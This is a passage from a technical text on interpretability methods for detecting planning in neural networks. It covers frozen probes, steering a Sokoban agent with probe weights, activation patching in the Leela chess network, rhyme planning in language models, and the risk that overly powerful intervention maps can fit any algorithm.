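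A tester could arrange this with the following design, which is a new proposal. She invents 200 people, assigns each an animal at random, and trains a copy of a language model to end any story about a person with that person's animal. She trains the decoder only on the unmodified model, then gives it the copy's activations from a story's opening sentence and asks which animal will appear at the end. A decoder that sees only the text should do no better than chance. If the activation decoder does better, the information must have come from the network, though the network may only have retrieved the animal associated with the name, without planning the story around it.

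If the decoder fails, the tester should check whether the decoder can name an animal the story has already mentioned. She should also avoid training the decoder on top of the modified model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a forum post about models with secret words, reports that an oracle trained on top of such a model rarely recovered that model's secret word.

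## Keeping the probe fixed and changing the network

Baselines, complexity curves and codelengths all compare one trained probe with another, and two probes may differ simply because one learned better. A tester can avoid this problem by training a single probe, freezing it, and applying it to the same network at different moments while the input stays the same. Write x for the input, h_t(x) for the activations after t rounds of internal computation, and f for the frozen probe. The probe's answer after round t is

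f(h_t(x))

Since f and x don't change, any change in the answer must come from the network. If the network stored only the board and the probe computed the future moves itself, the answer would be the same after every round.

Suppose a network runs Rule 90 internally, one step per round, and keeps the latest result in sixteen activations next to its copy of the input. A linear probe trained after round four to predict cell i four steps ahead learns to read cell i of the result. The same probe scores 100% after round four but 50% after rounds one, two and three, when that activation holds the XOR of other input cells and gives no information about the target. On a network that only copies its input, the activations never change, so any frozen probe has the same accuracy after every round.

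But the probe's accuracy can also rise when the network never looks ahead. Suppose a network copies its input four cells at a time, and the target is the value of cell 8 four steps ahead, which is the XOR of cells 4 and 12. An MLP probe with two hidden units, trained after the copy is complete, computes that XOR. Until cell 12 is copied in round three, its activation is 0 and the probe is right half the time. From round three on, the probe is always right, because the network has copied both cells the probe needs.

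### Giving the Sokoban agent time to think

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied suits this test because it runs through its layers three times before each move. They call each run a tick. In 1,000 episodes, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks with an unchanged board. At each tick, they applied the single-square linear probes they had trained on ordinary games and compared the decoded plan with what the player and the boxes later did. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both the player's moves and the box pushes.

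A probe that simulated the game from a fixed description of the board could not produce this rise. The agent's activations must have become more useful for predicting its behaviour, but this could happen without lookahead in two ways.

The agent may have been computing better features of the current board. For example, a convolutional network needs several passes to work out which squares the player can reach, because information spreads only one square at a time. A linear probe could use such features to better predict where the player will go.

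The activations may also have been settling into their usual format. The probes were trained on activations from the last tick of ordinary steps, most of them well into a game. At the first tick of an episode the agent's memory is almost empty, so the probes may read it badly even if the relevant information is already there. A tester could check for both problems by taking probes for present facts, such as the positions of the boxes and the squares the player can reach, and applying them unchanged at the same 15 ticks. If those scores level off after two or three ticks while the score for future moves keeps rising, neither explanation fits the results well.

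The labels record what the agent did after thinking, which also affects how to interpret the rise. If the extra time led the agent to a different solution, an early reading could accurately reflect its earlier plan and still count as wrong.

Other levels show more of what the agent does with the time. In these, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths, and found that the agent needed more time when the corridor was longer:

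| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

In the examples with the longest corridor, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end. Once it reached the mouth, the decoded plan switched from pushing the near box onto the target to pushing it out of the way. The solve rates alone would fit a simpler account, in which a signal that there is still a box to reach spreads along the corridor. The decoded paths make lookahead more plausible, though they come from a handful of examples.

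In some levels, a wall disappeared partway through, which opened a shorter route for a box. The decoded plan switched to the new route in some of these levels but stayed on the old one in others. A probe that computed routes from the current board should have switched every time, unless the activations did not represent the gap. The more natural explanation is that the probe was reading a route that the agent had stored earlier and not revised.

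The researchers also looked at when these abilities appear in training. They saved the agent after every million steps of play for the first 50 million of 250 million steps. They trained new probes for each saved version, because the labels depend on how that version plays. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each version could solve only if it first had five thinking steps. Versions with higher probe scores solved more levels this way, as did versions whose decoded plans improved more between the first tick and the fifteenth.

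We would expect this if the agent used the extra time to improve its plan. But most abilities improve early in training, so two measures can rise together without one explaining the other. Plotting the same graph for a probe of something irrelevant to planning would show how much of the correlation is specific to plans.

### Steering the agent with the probe's weights

In an intervention, the researcher changes the network's activations and watches what the network does. This tests whether the network uses the information that the probe found.

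A linear probe supplies a simple tool for this. Its weights w_k for an answer k form a direction, and moving the activations in that direction makes the probe more likely to answer k. Bush and colleagues added these weights to the activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

If the agent uses the same direction to store its plan, its behaviour should change to match.

They tested this on two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Each level had a short route and a long one, for the player to reach the boxes in one set and for one box to reach its target in the other. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the player or the box had moved that way. They counted an intervention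 as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

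Each figure averages five sets of vectors. The random vectors did surprisingly well on the player's path, but their results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. Some sets must have steered the agent often and others hardly at all, so testing only one could have been misleading. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short path can keep the agent from taking it. Leaving out the "never" vectors also hurt the player interventions much more than the box interventions, which suggests that much of the effect on the player's path comes from deterring the agent from the short one.

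These results are hard to attribute to computation by the probe. Each vector is the same 32 numbers in every level, so it can't contain the route for a particular level. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. The direction vector might still act as a simple command to step or push in that direction now, after which the agent would be on the long route and continue along it.

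Another experiment makes this reading less likely. It used 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent tends to block. The agent solved none of them without thinking time and the vast majority with it. The researchers then withheld the thinking time and added a single player vector at the mouth of the corridor, for stepping onto that square on the way in. This was highly successful in layer 2. The vector concerns where the player will walk later, but adding it changed what the agent did with the box. For that to happen, the agent's later computation has to take into account that a box on that square would be in the way.

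Vectors for pushing the box aside did no better than random ones in layer 2, but in layer 3 they worked much better than the player vectors. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, the result is also some of the better evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

An intervention's success also depends on its strength. The vectors had no effect on the agent when the researchers scaled them down. When they scaled them up too far, the intervention succeeded less often, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that occur in normal play. A failed intervention at one strength is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a direction.

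### Removing information from Leela

A researcher can also intervene without any probe. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching on Leela, which works as follows:

1. Take a puzzle that Leela solves and make a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as an added or missing piece.
2. Run Leela on both positions and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy.
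4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

If the fall is large, that square held information about the original position that Leela needed.

The choice of corruption determines what this test can detect. A drastic corruption would make almost every activation matter, so the researchers generated many small ones and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the output of a smaller, weaker network. This focuses the test on what Leela computes and the weaker network does not.

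The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the square where Leela's first move lands mattered most in late layers. In between, it was the square where the third move lands. Patching that square in layer 10 cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55. A cut of 0.55 would lower a probability of 50% to 37%, compared with the 13% mentioned earlier for the third move's square.

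They also looked for how this information reaches the first move. Patching the output of one attention head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect of any head in Leela. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this one weight to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would turn a probability of 50% into 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

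A probe's own simulation can't explain these effects, but patching shows only that the information on a square matters, not what that information is. The third move's square may matter because Leela has computed that a rook will land there. It may also matter because Leela represents a present fact about the square, such as that it is undefended and next to the king, and has learned to favor a sacrifice elsewhere in such positions.

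The bilinear probe's success shows that the third move can be recovered from these activations, and the patching shows that Leela's choice of first move depends on them. Neither result settles whether Leela represents the third move as a move, but the filter against the weaker network makes it less likely that a simple feature explains the effect.

The square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable importance, even where it differed from the first move's square. This fits less well with a step-by-step simulation than the other findings do. Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

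### When a language model stores something it doesn't use

In Sokoban and chess, the interventions mostly supported what the probes had found. In language models they have often gone the other way.

Hanna and Ameisen do not accept decoding alone as evidence of planning. They require an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later, which they call forward planning, and to write a context in which the word fits, which they call backward planning. When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would not be backward planning unless the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever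 the capital was.

They also report evidence against treating the success of Dong and colleagues' story probes as a sign of planning.

Swapping activations tests such a claim directly. The tester takes two opening sentences that lead the model to write about different animals, saves the activations at the last token of one, and inserts them at the last token of the other. If the animal is already settled by that point and the model uses what is stored there, the animal should change. If it rarely changes, the probe was reading something that doesn't determine the animal.

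The model could have a plan even if the swap fails. The plan might be at another token or in another layer, and the model can still recompute the animal from the original opening sentence. A tester should therefore also swap several tokens and layers together, after first checking that the method can transfer something the model certainly uses, such as a character's name.

*Where's the Plan?* reports a clear case in which probes can decode information that a model does not use. The study asked language models to write the second line of a rhyming couplet and trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before that word appeared. In the largest models of three families (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B), these probes did clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line. In the Gemma models, the largest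 gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On this evidence alone, a tester might have concluded that all three large models had planned their rhyme by the line break.

The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this in layer 33 changed the rhyme to the new sound in 63% of samples. In the other two models, the effect was close to zero in every layer, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did work. These models apparently attend to that word directly when producing the rhyme, instead of using the copy of the information at the line break. The researchers suggest that such a copy could arise simply because the line break attends to the word before it.

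In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. The researchers traced this shift to five attention heads. Replacing the heads' output at the line break produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples. Changing only what the heads received from the last word produced it in 57%.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. Its confidence interval is 48% to 78%, and the results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the difference from the other two models.

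Even Gemma's result may not involve a future word. The intervention moved the output toward a family of rhymes, such as words that end like "night", and the first line already sets the rhyme sound. A model would pass the test if it carried this sound forward to the line break but chose a word only at the end of the second line. To show that the model had already chosen a word, the researchers would need to swap activations between two couplets with the same rhyme sound but different final words, and see whether the final word changed.

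Hanna and Ameisen looked for the second condition in couplets written by the Qwen3 models. They used transcoders, auxiliary models that re-express part of a layer's computation as a long list of features, most of them zero on any given input and each ideally tied to one concept. At the end of the first line, they found features for the sound that the second line should rhyme with. They multiplied these features by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial, since even the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention.

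To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets, so the earlier words in the steered lines did not make that rhyme measurably more likely. By the researchers' definition, the models planned forward but not backward.

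They did find both conditions over a much shorter distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The researchers found features for the coming noun that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that often failed on their own. Boosting random features did not help.

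The noun features might have directly made "an" more likely, just because the two often occur together. The researchers tested this by boosting the noun features while holding all the model's other features constant. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, such as those for saying "a" or "an". This is good evidence that a representation of a later word influences the choice of an earlier one. But this process doesn't involve comparing one noun with another, so it falls short of the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require.

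### An intervention can also be too powerful

Sutter and colleagues show that interventions don't solve the problem of probe capacity if the researcher trains a sufficiently powerful model to decide how to change the activations, even though the network itself has to respond to the changes.

In one of their tasks, the network receives four inputs and must determine whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?". A natural algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. To test whether a network does the same, the researcher trains a reversible alignment map on a layer's activations and assigns some of the map's outputs to each equality.

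Suppose both pairs are equal in one input, so the right output is "yes", and the first pair is unequal in a second input. The researcher runs the network on both, converts the activations, copies the numbers for the first equality from the second run into the first run, converts back, and lets the network finish. The algorithm would now compare "unequal" with "equal" and output "no". The score is the share of such swaps, on held-out inputs, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

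Their theorem, that a sufficiently complex map can fit any algorithm to any network, rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. Finite strings of text meet this condition.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
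5. The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the second assumption holds with probability one for standard transformers. The third can fail in principle, because some language models may be unable to give certain words the highest probability, but this seems to be rare in practice. Because of the fifth, the theorem doesn't cover networks that fail at the task, although the experiments do.

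Roughly, the result holds because every input produces different activations and every output is reachable from some activations. A powerful enough map can therefore identify the input, compute the algorithm's output, and insert activations that make the network produce it. The MLP probe on the copying network succeeded in the same way, except that here the network's remaining layers produce the answer.

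Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the equality task and compared several kinds of map. With linear maps, the score for the natural algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the two equalities stop being separate. With nonlinear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer and no longer supported that conclusion. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored more than 80% on this yes-or-no task.

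A similar pattern appeared in the Pythia language models, on a task with two named people. The model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the first step. The linear map's score followed the model's progress much more closely and came near 100% only at the end. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task too.

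Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the map to linear functions when there is good reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and the paper offers no principled rule for doing so. Sutter and colleagues also emphasize the need to test whether the map generalizes, which theirs failed to do on new names.

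The theorem is a much smaller threat to the other interventions described here. Patching a square in Leela, or a line break in Gemma, copies activations exactly as the network produced them and involves no trained map. The Sokoban vectors come from training, but each has only 32 numbers and the researchers applied it the same way in every level. The threat is serious when a tester trains an MLP to rewrite a network's activations so that it follows a different plan, because the MLP could work out the moves of that plan and feed them to the network one at a time.

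A tester should therefore begin with swaps that need no training, and try fixed vectors if the swaps fail or are too crude. If she needs a trained map, she should fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights, and test both on levels not used to fit either map. If the random copy follows the plan just as well, the map is computing the moves itself.
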